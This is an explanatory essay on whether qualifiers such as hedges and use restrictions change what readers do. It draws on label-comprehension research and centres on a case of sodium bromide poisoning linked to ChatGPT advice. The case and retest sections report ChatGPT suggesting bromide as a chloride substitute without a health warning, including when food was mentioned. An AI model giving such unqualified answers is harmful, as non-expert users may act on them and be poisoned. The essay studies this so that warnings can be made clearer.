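# When a hedge in an AI assistant's answer fails to change what the reader does

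## Hedges, use restrictions and disclaimers, and what it takes for one to work

A qualifier is any wording that limits a statement. A forecaster puts "probably" before "rain", a manufacturer prints "indoor use only" on a heater, and a website adds that nothing on it is legal advice. An AI assistant's answer may contain a fact that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, with only a short qualifier to mark the difference. The reader is often a non-expert with nobody at hand to check the answer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide. He ate it in place of table salt after reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".

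Long before chatbots, researchers were asking whether such words change what people believe and do. Most of the evidence comes from researchers in ergonomics, medicine and science communication, who have tested warnings, labels and statements of uncertainty for decades.

### Three kinds of qualifier

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, as in "Vinegar will probably remove the limescale." A use restriction limits the purpose, manner or people for which a fact holds, as in "Vinegar removes limescale from glass and steel, but do not use it on marble." A disclaimer is a general statement about the limits of a source or its evidence, such as a line at the foot of a web page of household tips that reads "Readers send in these tips and we do not test them."

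A hedge expresses how sure the speaker is, a use restriction limits what the fact applies to, and a disclaimer concerns how far to trust the source. Suppose someone wants to remove limescale from a marble worktop. After reading that vinegar "probably" removes limescale, they could still reasonably try it, since the word suggests at worst that the limescale will stay. A disclaimer might lead a careful person to look for a second source. Only a use restriction, such as "not on marble", gives them a reason not to use the vinegar. Acid always damages marble, so better evidence could make the hedge unnecessary but not the restriction.

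Research on uncertainty supports part of this division. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty, which is about the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the underlying knowledge. In its example of a criminal trial, "beyond reasonable doubt" expresses direct uncertainty about guilt, while a lawyer who questions the forensic expert's competence raises indirect uncertainty. Hedges mostly express direct uncertainty, and disclaimers mostly express indirect uncertainty. Use restrictions fit neither category because they need not express any doubt, so the evidence about them comes mainly from research on warnings and product labels.

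VanDyke, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing, risk perceptions*, use "hedging" more broadly, both for single words such as "might" and for whole sentences about the limitations of research. Many of those sentences would count as disclaimers under the narrower definitions above, so whether a result about "hedging" applies to the word "likely" depends on the wording tested.

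### Notice, understand, apply, act

A qualifier changes what a reader does only if the reader notices it, understands it, applies it to their own case and acts on it. This sequence follows the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues developed for safety warnings. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a source sending a warning through a channel to a receiver. The warning then passes through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation, and ends in behaviour. Processing continues from stage to stage only "if not blocked in some way" (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010, *Preface to the Special Issue*).

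C-HIP has no separate stage in which readers work out whether a message applies to them. Such a stage would add little for a warning on a ladder, which applies to anyone standing on it. A use restriction applies only to some readers, and they have to recognise that they are among them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats this as a separate step when companies want to sell a drug without a prescription. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes studies that test whether people understand the label and can use it in a hypothetical situation. *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), also from FDA, covers studies that test whether people can apply the label to their own health. An actual use study tracks what they then do with the drug.

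Many readers never take in a hedge or disclaimer. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, reviewed nearly twenty years of research and concluded that fewer than half of consumers read the whole package label before taking a medicine. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five experiments in which people recognised uncertainty when the text stated it outright, in words or in numbers, but not when the only sign of it was a word such as "estimated" or "about". They may have skipped the word or read it and thought nothing of it. Position can help a good deal. Wogalter and colleagues cite a study in which 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using.

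Someone who notices a qualifier may still misunderstand it. In an example from van der Bles and colleagues, one person might read "likely" as a chance of at least 50% and another as at least 75%. People can also mistake a statement about the strength of evidence for one about the size of a risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, so processed meat and cigarettes are both in the category "carcinogenic to humans". Van der Bles and colleagues report considerable public confusion because the category doesn't indicate the size of the risk.

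People can understand a restriction and still fail to apply it to themselves. Catlin and Brass describe the tests of a non-prescription label for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. About 90% of participants understood the individual warnings about age, pregnancy, liver disease and so on. In an actual use study, 209 people believed they could start taking the drug at once, but FDA reviewers found that only 3 of them were right on every criterion on the label. Some of that gap is expected because small error rates add up. If people got each of six criteria right 90% of the time, independently, only about 53% would get all six right. The choice of group may also explain some of it, because the 209 didn't include anyone who had correctly ruled themselves out. Even so, high scores on individual warnings were a poor guide to what people concluded about themselves. Making a warning personal seems to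 help people apply it. In an experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, a warning that included the participant's name produced more compliance than one that didn't.

Readers can also notice and understand a qualifier, see that it applies to them, and go ahead anyway. FDA gives the example of a 54-year-old who knows a product is meant for people of 55 and over but takes it because their birthday is less than a month away. Reviewers may reasonably accept that decision. It is more worrying that some people believe they can choose their own dose whatever the label says. Catlin and Brass report a link between this belief and exceeding the limits for common painkillers.

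Readers can also notice a hedge without changing their judgment. VanDyke and colleagues showed 203 American adults advertisements for a fictional genetic-testing company, some with added clauses about the limits of the test. Readers rated the hedged versions higher for drawing attention to limitations and uncertainties, at 4.95 against 4.29 on a seven-point scale. Yet the hedges had no direct effect on trust, perceived risk or attitudes to the test, except that people who had already taken a genetic test trusted the advertisement more when it contained hedges. With about fifty people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect but would probably have detected a large one.

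### Why a belief can move while the action stays put

Sometimes a hedge does change what the reader believes and the reader still does the same thing. A little decision theory explains how.

Suppose a reader is deciding whether to act on a piece of information. If the action turns out well, the reader gains a benefit *b*. If it turns out badly, the reader suffers a harm *h*, in the same units. Let *p* be the reader's own estimate of the probability of harm, and let doing nothing be worth zero. Acting then has an expected value of

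(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *h*

and this is above zero whenever

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the believed probability of harm above which a reader no longer acts on the information.

The threshold idea comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses *B* for the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* for the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which equals *H*/(*B* + *H*). This is one minus the reader's threshold, because the doctor's probability is the chance that acting is right and the reader's is the chance that acting is wrong. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds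 in medicine* gives two extremes. Doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, since delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* = 1 and *h* = 2, so the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. A reader who starts with *p* = 10% expects to gain 0.7 by acting. If a hedge raises *p* to 25%, the expected gain falls by nearly two thirds, to 0.25, but the reader still acts because it is positive. A researcher who asked readers about risk would find a clear effect of the hedge, even though it had not changed their behaviour.

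If *p* stays at 10% but the answer names a serious harm, so that the reader takes *h* to be 20, the threshold drops to 1/21, a little under 5%. Acting now has an expected value of −1.1, so the reader does not act, though they are no less sure of the fact.

A hedge raises *p*, the reader's estimate of the chance of harm, but often not by enough to change what they do. Naming the consequence can also raise *h*, how bad they expect the harm to be. Wogalter and colleagues accordingly recommend "Severe lung injury can result" over "You could be injured". In the studies they review, more explicit warnings were associated with higher perceived severity, stronger intentions to be careful and more use of protective equipment. A use restriction can be even more effective if the reader applies it. The owner of the marble worktop, for example, goes straight from a vague sense of risk to near-certainty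 of damage.

Readers also differ in how heavily they weigh harm. Someone who gives it twice the weight, so that *h* = 4 in the first example, has a threshold of 20%. The hedge that raised *p* to 25% is enough to stop them. The same wording can therefore change what a cautious minority does without affecting other readers.

The formula is a simplification. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that people often depart from expected utility, the theory behind it, and that the thresholds it gives have typically seemed implausible compared with those of practising doctors. Other theorists have based thresholds on regret, or on how intuition and deliberation interact. But as long as a person has some cut-off, their belief can change a lot without changing what they do, provided it stays on the same side of that cut-off.

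### What studies measure

Whether a qualifier is said to "work" depends on which outcome the researchers measured. The table lists five recurring kinds of outcome, from the furthest from action to the closest.

| Outcome | What the participant does | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Restates the message or answers questions about its meaning | Understanding |
| Rated certainty | Scores how sure or how likely the claim seems | Belief about the fact |
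| Trust | Scores the message or its source for honesty, accuracy and so on | Belief about the source |
| Stated intention | Reports what they would do | A forecast of action |
| Observed choice | Buys, takes, declines or puts on protective gear | Action |

Wogalter and colleagues would ideally have every study observe people's choices in the real setting. They accept that cost and risk often rule this out, since researchers can't ethically let participants poison themselves to test a label. Mayhorn and Wogalter mention virtual reality as one way to avoid the danger. Most researchers instead measure stated intention, which is the next closest measure and can detect real differences between qualifiers. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* reports a randomised experiment in which people who read that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19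 was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear the protection, than people who read that it was of high quality.

Stated intentions are still not fully reliable. Wogalter and colleagues note that ratings of hazard, likely injury, carefulness and likelihood of compliance correlate so strongly that they seem to measure a single thing. A participant who says "I would comply" may mean little more than "this looks dangerous". FDA states that comprehension data do not predict consumer behaviour, and that even a person's decision that a drug suits them does not necessarily predict whether they will use it, or use it correctly. Observed behaviour has its own bias. Catlin and Brass warn that people who know they are in a study may follow the label more closely than they would at home.

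The figure also depends on whose choices it counts. Suppose 100 people read an answer that is safe for 90 of them, and all 100 act on it. A study that scores correct decisions across everyone will report 90%, although the qualifier failed all ten people who needed it. For this reason FDA (2023), in its briefing on the contraceptive pill Opill, made "deselection" the critical endpoint of self-selection studies, meaning a correct decision not to use the product by someone who should not use it. The people who should have decided against the pill included women with unexplained vaginal bleeding, which can be a sign of cancer. According to testimony from NCHR, a health research organisation, more than half of the participants who had such bleeding and had not discussed it with a doctor wrongly decided that the pill was appropriate for them.

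## The sodium bromide case and how its qualifier could be read

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but blood tests showed a chloride level of 126 mmol/L (normal range 98 to 108) and an anion gap of −21. The anion gap is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels, here 141 − 126 − 36, and is normally above zero. A large negative gap can mean that the test has counted something else as chloride, as the hospital's type of test does with bromide.

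Within a day he was hallucinating. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water that staff offered him, and he tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic. With advice from Poison Control, they decided that the most likely cause was bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromism was once common because many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide salts. It became rare after US regulators removed the salts between 1975 and 1989.

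The man's bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, against a reference range of 0.9 to 7.3 mg/L. A European Food Safety Authority review, *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, describes infants on bromide treatment for seizures who had skin eruptions or other adverse effects at 890 to 1,230 mg/L. The man recovered over a three-week stay, stopped taking risperidone before he was discharged, and was still well two weeks later.

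As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to run a "personal experiment" in removing chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Doctors once gave similar advice. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, reports that Meredith Clymer of New York prescribed the compound for epilepsy. It tasted "very like common salt", so patients could use it instead of salt on bread, butter or eggs. The man in Seattle would have had little warning from the taste.

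### The missing conversation

The doctors use a single clause to describe what ChatGPT told him: "chloride can be swapped with bromide, though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". They had no access to his conversation log and accept that they will never know for certain what answer he received. Nobody has published the question he typed. From the timing, the doctors think he used "ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0". *ChatGPT caused psychosis via poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, never officially named a model "ChatGPT 4.0", which leaves some doubt about whether the doctors meant GPT-4 or the later GPT-4o.

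It is unclear who supplied the qualifier. ChatGPT's answer may have limited the swap to other purposes, and the man may have read that limit. Or he may have read only that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors added the rest as their guess about what the answer had meant. The grammar slightly supports the first reading, because the whole clause depends on the verb "had read", but the word "likely" fits the second rather better. In either case, the exact wording is the doctors', and it rests on the memory of a man recovering from an illness that can damage memory.

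Journalists differed on the same point. The Guardian's *Man develops rare condition after ChatGPT query over stopping eating salt* (2025) says the man took bromide "despite reading" the qualifier. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* attributes the reference to cleaning to the doctors. Gizmodo's *Man Follows Diet Advice From ChatGPT, Ends Up With Psychosis* says ChatGPT had apparently told him he could make the swap "safely", but the case report gives no basis for that word.

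### Retests of ChatGPT

The doctors also tried ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, on a date they do not give. They asked what chloride can be replaced with, and its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Several accounts confuse this test with the patient's conversation. Newser's *Maybe Don't Use ChatGPT for Health Advice* (2025) presents the phrase about cleaning as part of the reply to the doctors. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* (2025) says the clinicians "repeated the query", which would have required knowing what the patient had asked. A later Live Science article, *Diagnostic dilemma*, says they asked how to remove chloride from the diet, but the question the clinicians report did not mention diet.

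That last mistake makes the test look more damning than it was. Bromide is reasonable to mention when someone asks a general chemistry question, though an answer without a warning is incomplete. Offering it to someone who has asked what to eat would be a much worse error. The doctors' test shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could give the incomplete chemistry answer, but not what ChatGPT would have told someone who had explained that he was changing his diet.

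404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* describes another test, which a journalist ran on the morning of 7 August 2025, but does not name the model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that day, going by the date in Smith (2025), *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*, so the answers could have come from the new model or an older one. The journalist asked "what can chloride be replaced with?" and ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide as one of several substitutes in salts. It then asked whether there was a specific context, the kind of question the doctors had found missing in their own test. When the journalist added "in food", ChatGPT listed other salty things, including MSG and liquid aminos, a seasoning similar to soy sauce, but did not warn against eating the sodium bromide it had suggested.

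A user who stopped at the first reply would therefore have left with bromide as the suggestion, and would have received more suitable ones only by answering the follow-up question. When the journalist also asked specifically about sodium chloride, the reply included "yes… in some contexts", a restriction that doesn't help a reader who doesn't know which contexts are safe.

OpenAI said GPT-5 would be more proactive at "flagging potential concerns" about health, The Guardian reported. Neither test can confirm this, because the doctors used an older model and 404 Media may have too. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which users should not rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. That disclaimer applied to the man's conversation whatever the answer itself contained, but it included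 no information about bromide.

### What a reader infers from a helpful answer

Suppose ChatGPT's answer did contain the sentence as the doctors wrote it. Many people would take it as a reason not to eat bromide, because "though" marks a contrast and "other purposes" suggests uses other than food. But the sentence doesn't rule out eating it, and a sensible reader could conclude that bromide was probably fine. The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation helps explain how.

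Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that people in conversation usually cooperate to some degree. They expect each contribution to suit the purpose of the conversation at that point, an expectation he calls the cooperative principle. He divides it into maxims under which speakers should give enough information but not too much, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. Because listeners assume that speakers are following these maxims, they infer things that nobody has stated, which Grice calls implicatures.

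The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives one of his examples, in which one person mentions being low on gas and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The listener assumes the station is open, because otherwise the reply would be useless. People make such inferences all the time, mostly without being aware of it.

The man with the salt experiment wanted something to put on his food. If an answer to his question named bromide, he would assume, by the maxim of relevance, that he could eat it. Grice compares conversation to help in the kitchen. Someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect to be handed salt, and someone mixing the ingredients does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth.

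He also thought that giving too much information could mislead listeners, who may think there is "some particular point" in the extra material. For a person planning a diet, a fact about cleaning is extra material. The doctors think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. A reader who expects ChatGPT to answer like an expert can therefore reasonably take the mere mention of bromide as a sign that it is suitable.

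How the qualifier could be read depends largely on what the man had asked. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, defines an utterance as relevant if it addresses the question under discussion, meaning the question that the participants have accepted and are trying to answer. People often leave this question unspoken and rely on others to infer it, and their practical goals tend to decide which questions they take up.

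One question can also include another. In Roberts's example, a complete answer to "What do you like?" also answers "What food do you like?" A complete answer to "What can replace chloride?" would likewise cover what can replace it in food, but a bare list of chemicals does not. If the man typed only the general question, ChatGPT had no indication that he cared about food, and he may have read a partial answer about chemistry as a full answer about diet. Asking about context, as ChatGPT did in the 404 Media test, can reveal which question the user has in mind.

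If he did mention his diet, the misunderstanding is harder to excuse, because the question under discussion was then explicitly about food and the answer should have mentioned bromide only as something to avoid.

An implicature depends on what the reader assumes about the speaker, even if the assumption is wrong. Grice's account can therefore apply to a chatbot's answer, despite the reasonable objection that he was describing people with a common aim, whereas a language model may name bromide simply because it often appears beside chloride in chemistry texts. A reader who thinks of ChatGPT as a knowledgeable helper will draw the same conclusion from its answer as from a pharmacist's, but one who thinks of it as a search engine that returns loosely related facts has less reason to.

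### Four versions of the sentence

Hedges usually make a statement more cautious, but "likely" in the doctors' sentence weakens the restriction on what the swap is for, which is the only part that might have protected the reader. The claim that bromide can replace chloride has no hedge. The reader learns that the swap is probably meant for something other than food, which leaves some chance that it is meant for food as well. People interpret "likely" differently, so they will differ on how large that chance is.

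The reader also has to infer that "other purposes" means "purposes other than eating", which is clear enough if the conversation has been about food but much less clear if it has not. "Such as cleaning" gives one example and leaves open which other uses are included.

To get from there to "do not eat it", the reader needs another implicature. If bromide were also fit to eat, a cooperative answerer would presumably have said so, since that is what the reader wants to know. This inference is sensible but cancellable, meaning the speaker could withdraw it without contradiction. "Bromide works for cleaning, and you can cook with it too" is dangerously false but not self-contradictory, and the same sentence about vinegar or baking soda would be true.

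The table applies this test to the doctors' sentence and three close variants, on the assumption that the user asked about food.

| Wording | What the reader still has to work out | Could the speaker add "and you can cook with it too"? |
|---|---|---|
| "Chloride can be swapped with bromide, though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning." | Whether food is an exception to "likely" | Yes |
| "Chloride can likely be swapped with bromide for other purposes, such as cleaning." | Whether the swap works, and whether it also suits food | Yes |
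| "Chloride can be swapped with bromide, but only for other purposes, such as cleaning." | That "other" means "other than food" | No, once "other" is clear |
| "Chloride can be swapped with bromide for cleaning, but not in food." | How bad it would be to eat it | No |

Moving "likely" to the front, as in the second version, puts the doubt on the chemistry and does nothing to stop anyone from eating bromide. "Only" helps because it excludes every purpose outside the restriction. The reader still has to remember what "other" refers to, which is harder if they copy the sentence into their notes or come back to it a week later. "Not in food" avoids that problem by naming the use the reader has in mind.

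A urologist who retold the case in The Mining Journal's *Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025) used almost the same wording. He wrote that bromide can replace chloride for cleaning, for example, "but not as a dietary component". He already knew the outcome, so he knew which use to rule out. The table cannot show how many more readers would avoid bromide after reading "not in food" than after reading "likely for other purposes". Measuring that would require an experiment.

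### How the mention can outweigh the qualifier

Mentioning bromide suggests that it is suitable for a diet, and the qualifier suggests the opposite. Some invented figures show how the first suggestion can outweigh the second even when the reader notices the qualifier and takes it seriously.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

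Suppose a reader has no idea whether bromide is safe to eat in place of salt, and so starts with odds of 1 to 1 that it is. The reader assumes that a cooperative answerer would mention bromide with a probability of 0.6 if it were safe and only 0.05 if it were not. The mention therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.05, or 12, which leaves the reader about 92% sure that bromide is safe to eat.

Next comes the qualifier. Suppose that an answerer who has mentioned bromide would add "though likely for other purposes" with a probability of 0.2 if it were edible and 0.7 if it were not. The odds become

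1 × (0.6 / 0.05) × (0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 3.4

or about 77%. The qualifier is fairly strong evidence against eating bromide, since it is three and a half times as likely to appear if bromide is inedible. It just isn't strong enough to undo the effect of the mention.

The result changes if the reader expects the answerer to name things that have little to do with the request.

| Probability of mentioning bromide if edible / if not | Belief that it is edible after the mention | Belief after the qualifier |
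|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.05 | 92% | 77% |
| 0.6 / 0.3 | 67% | 36% |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 50% | 22% |

In the bottom row, the answerer is equally likely to mention bromide whether or not it is edible, so the mention is not evidence either way. The same qualifier then leaves the reader fairly sure that bromide is not food. A qualifier that works well in a list of chemical facts may therefore fail in an answer to someone who has asked what to eat.

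For a reader who weighs a benefit of 1 against a harm of 2, the action threshold from the previous section was a 33% chance of harm. In the top row, the qualifier raises the believed chance that bromide is harmful from 8% to 23%, which is still below the threshold, so the reader eats it. If the reader knew that the harm could be weeks of psychosis and put it at 20, the threshold would fall below 5%, and the reader would avoid bromide even at the 8% believed after the bare mention.

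Using the same phrase more reliably would not solve the problem. If answerers added "though likely for other purposes" every time they mentioned something inedible, raising the probability from 0.7 to 1, the reader would still be 71% sure that bromide was edible, because one edible substance in five would come with the same phrase. But hardly anyone would write "but not in food" about something edible. If the probability of that were 0.01, and the probability of writing it about something inedible were still 0.7, the reader's belief would fall to about 15%.

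The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who already knew bromide as a pool chemical might start with 1 to 4 odds of harm, and would end at 46% after both the mention and the qualifier. That is above a 33% threshold for harm, so this reader would leave the bromide alone. Real readers do not calculate this way, and nobody knows which figures would have suited this patient. The example shows only that a person could read the whole sentence, reason sensibly from a mistaken view of the answerer, and still conclude that bromide was probably safe.

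### Other explanations for what he did

The man may never have seen a qualifier. If the remark about cleaning came from the doctors, ChatGPT's answer may have offered bromide with no limit on its use. The retests slightly support this idea, since neither the doctors nor 404 Media report that ChatGPT limited bromide to cleaning. But neither published the full reply, and the man may have asked something quite different.

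Another possibility is that the answer contained a qualifier and he missed it. People skip much of the text on medicine labels, and a few words at the end of a sentence are easy to overlook. But the doctors had no log, so if the qualifier was in the answer, they most likely learned of it from him, in which case he must have noticed it at some point. If he missed it entirely, the doctors would have had to guess the wording correctly.

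This difficulty doesn't arise if he forgot the limit. He could have read it, forgotten it by the time he ordered the sodium bromide or during the three months he was eating it, and remembered it in hospital when the doctors asked. The case report gives no dates for the conversation or the purchase, so we can't tell how long he would have had to remember it.

He may instead have misread the sentence, as in the Bayesian example, and thought it left open the use of bromide in food. Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice*, writes that the man felt encouraged by what he saw as scientific endorsement. That would fit a misreading well, but the case report does not mention this feeling.

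He may instead have understood the qualifier and gone ahead anyway. He, or at least his doctors, called what he was doing an experiment. He had already looked for published support for cutting out chloride, found none, and continued. His vegetarian diet was so restrictive that he was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate, and he distilled his own water. Having gone this far from ordinary dietary advice, he might well have treated "likely for other purposes" as another conventional opinion to test.

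In *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary, the psychiatrist Sharon Packer treats the patient's distilling of water as a reason to ask about earlier paranoid tendencies or orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. She attributes the distilling to a fear of contamination, but the case report doesn't give his reason or the date he began. If he started during the three months he took bromide, the habit could have been an effect of the poisoning.

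At the hospital, he accused his neighbour of poisoning him and did not at first mention the bromide, which suggests he had not known he was taking a serious risk. But he was already becoming psychotic, so this is weak evidence about what he had believed three months earlier. He might also have understood that bromide was not meant for food without realising that it could make him ill.

Some of these explanations could be true together, and all of them lead to the same result, that he ate sodium bromide. The conversation log would show what he asked and whether the answer contained a qualifier, but not whether he noticed the qualifier or how he understood it, unless he mentioned it in a reply. His doctors could have asked him, but his answer would have depended on his memory after a long illness. The log also could not show what he would have done if the qualifier had been plainer.

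A single case also can't show how often such a qualifier fails. Anyone who read a similar answer and decided against bromide had no reason to go to hospital, so no doctor wrote a report about them. People who came to harm may be missing from the record too. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that harm from chatbot advice usually leaves no trace outside the company that runs the chatbot, whereas a harmful drug generates reports that regulators can collect. They propose giving users a right to access their own health conversations, so that they can show them to a doctor, and a system for collecting and investigating harmful exchanges like the one for drug reports.

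With such records, researchers could at least see which words people had read before they were harmed. To find out whether different words would have protected them, researchers need to give different wordings to similar groups and compare what each group does.

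## "For external use only": a use restriction on medicine labels

Researchers have made that kind of comparison with medicine labels, including "For external use only", which means that a cream or lotion should go on the skin and not into the mouth. This use restriction has no hedge, so it is firmer than "though likely for other purposes", but "external", like "other", leaves the reader to work out which uses it excludes.

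### Asking patients what the label means

*Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (Davis, Wolf and colleagues, 2006) reports a July 2003 study of 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport, Louisiana. Researchers showed each patient eight of the small warning stickers that American pharmacies put on prescription bottles. Pharmacists and doctors had helped to pick the eight that patients most needed to understand. A research assistant asked "what does this label mean to you?", wrote down each reply, and marked it correct only if it covered every part of the message. A second assistant, who did not know how well the patient could read, checked the scores, and a panel of five experts judged the 317 replies (out of 2,008) that the assistants could not score.

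The researchers then tested each patient's reading with a list of health words. They classed patients who read at or below US sixth-grade level (about age 12) as having low literacy, those at seventh- or eighth-grade level as having marginal literacy, and those above that as having functional literacy. The table gives the share of each group who explained five of the labels correctly.

| Label | Reading level of the text | Low literacy (74 people) | Marginal (78) | Functional (99) |
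|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | Beginner | 78.4% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| For external use only | Below first grade | 8.1% | 64.1% | 77.8% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | Fifth grade | 46.0% | 84.6% | 77.8% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication | Eighth grade | 41.9% | 65.4% | 59.6% |
| Do not take dairy products, antacids, or iron preparations within 1 hour… | Tenth grade | 0.0% | 6.4% | 14.1% |

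The reading levels are calculated from sentence length and how common the words are in popular writing. By that measure, "For external use only" is about as easy as "Take with food", yet the low-literacy group did nearly ten times worse on it. They did five times better on the label about alcohol, even though it is much harder by the same measure. Only about 53% of all 251 patients explained "For external use only" correctly.

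Davis and colleagues suggest that the label may have failed because it does not state a specific action and uses unfamiliar words or ideas. "Take with food" and "Do not drink alcoholic beverages" tell the patient what to do or avoid. "For external use only" has no verb and mentions neither skin nor swallowing. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because the existing labels they compared differed in many ways.

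The 8.1% figure probably exaggerates the danger. The patients saw copies of the stickers without any medicine, whereas someone holding a tube of cream has other clues about where it goes. Some people may also know not to drink a lotion but be unable to explain "external" to a stranger. The scoring rule is less of a concern here because it was strictest for labels with several instructions, and this label has a single message.

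But the product itself can mislead people too. Benadryl Extra Strength Itch Stopping Gel is for use on the skin, while other Benadryl products are meant to be swallowed. FDA warned consumers not to swallow the gel, whose active ingredient can cause hallucinations, confusion and unconsciousness in large doses. HealthDay's *FDA Warns Consumers Against Swallowing Topical Benadryl* reports that the manufacturer added a prominent "For Skin Use Only" to the label and a sticker with the same words to the cap. FDA also advised consumers and pharmacies to store skin products away from those for swallowing, which helps even people who never read the label.

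### How people misread "external"

A companion paper, *Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy* (Wolf, Davis and colleagues, 2006), looks more closely at the 74 patients with low literacy. It counts seven of them as correct on "For external use only", whereas the 8.1% in the first paper amounts to six, a negligible difference. All seven read at a fourth- to sixth-grade level, and none of the 28 patients below that level explained the label correctly.

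One common wrong answer was "Use extreme caution in how you take it". The researchers think people recognised the first few letters of "external" and guessed the rest. Other patients thought the label meant "take only if you need it" or "for adults not kids".

These mistakes could lead to different behaviour. An adult who thinks a lotion is only for adults knows there is a restriction but has the wrong one, and would see no reason not to swallow it. Someone who reads "extreme caution" has turned a ban on swallowing into a general warning. Much like a hedge, this misreading may make them more nervous about the medicine and lead them to take less of it, but they still think of it as something to swallow.

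The picture on the sticker made matters worse, because patients often took it to mean "radioactive", "chills or shaking" or "take anywhere". One patient who seemed to rely on the picture thought the medicine would make them dizzy. About 42% of the patients also used colour to judge how serious a label was, taking red to mean danger, yellow to mean caution, and blue, white or green to mean a less important recommendation.

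Patients could misread even a label that named a clear action. Some took "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" as an instruction to chew the pill so that it would dissolve. Wolf and colleagues point out that people who struggle with reading may pick out one or two familiar words and build a meaning around them. A reader who recognizes "chew" and "swallow" but misses "not" can think the label says to chew the pill. Naming the action in simple words therefore helps somewhat, but patients can still misread a short negative instruction.

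### Testing plainer labels

Several of the same researchers later tested rewritten labels on 500 adults at four clinics in Chicago and Shreveport (Wolf, Davis and colleagues, 2010, *Improving Prescription Drug Warnings to Promote Patient Comprehension*). They assigned each person to one of three versions of nine warnings and asked what the warnings meant. A panel judged the replies without knowing which version each person had seen.

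| Version | Correct explanations |
|---|---|
| Standard labels | 80.3% |
| Plain language | 90.6% |
| Plain language with new icons | 92.1% |

Plain language cut misreadings by just over half, from 19.7% to 9.4%. Patients understood the standard labels far better in this study than most of the labels in the earlier one. But the two studies used different sets of labels and different patients, so the useful comparison is between the three versions.

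In Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010), Michael Wolf, who led the research, gives the change from "For external use only" to "Use only on your skin" as an example of replacing abstract wording with something clearer. The new label replaces "external" with a familiar word and makes "use" a verb, which addresses both of the problems that Davis and colleagues suspected. But the label makes both changes at once, and the percentages in the table cover all nine warnings, so they don't show which change helped more or how much this label improved.

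Adding icons to the plain text made no statistically significant difference for patients as a whole, but for those with low literacy it multiplied the odds of a correct explanation by about 3.2. If 80% of such readers understood the plain text, adding icons would raise that to about 93%. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.5) because only about a fifth of the 500 people had low literacy and the researchers divided them among three versions.

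The new icons may have worked because graphic designers developed them with patients, based on what each message brought to mind. Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine quotes Wolf as saying that a widely used icon of a pregnant woman "resembles an olive". The replacement showed a woman in silhouette with a visible bump. An icon tested without patients' help could easily repeat the "radioactive" problem.

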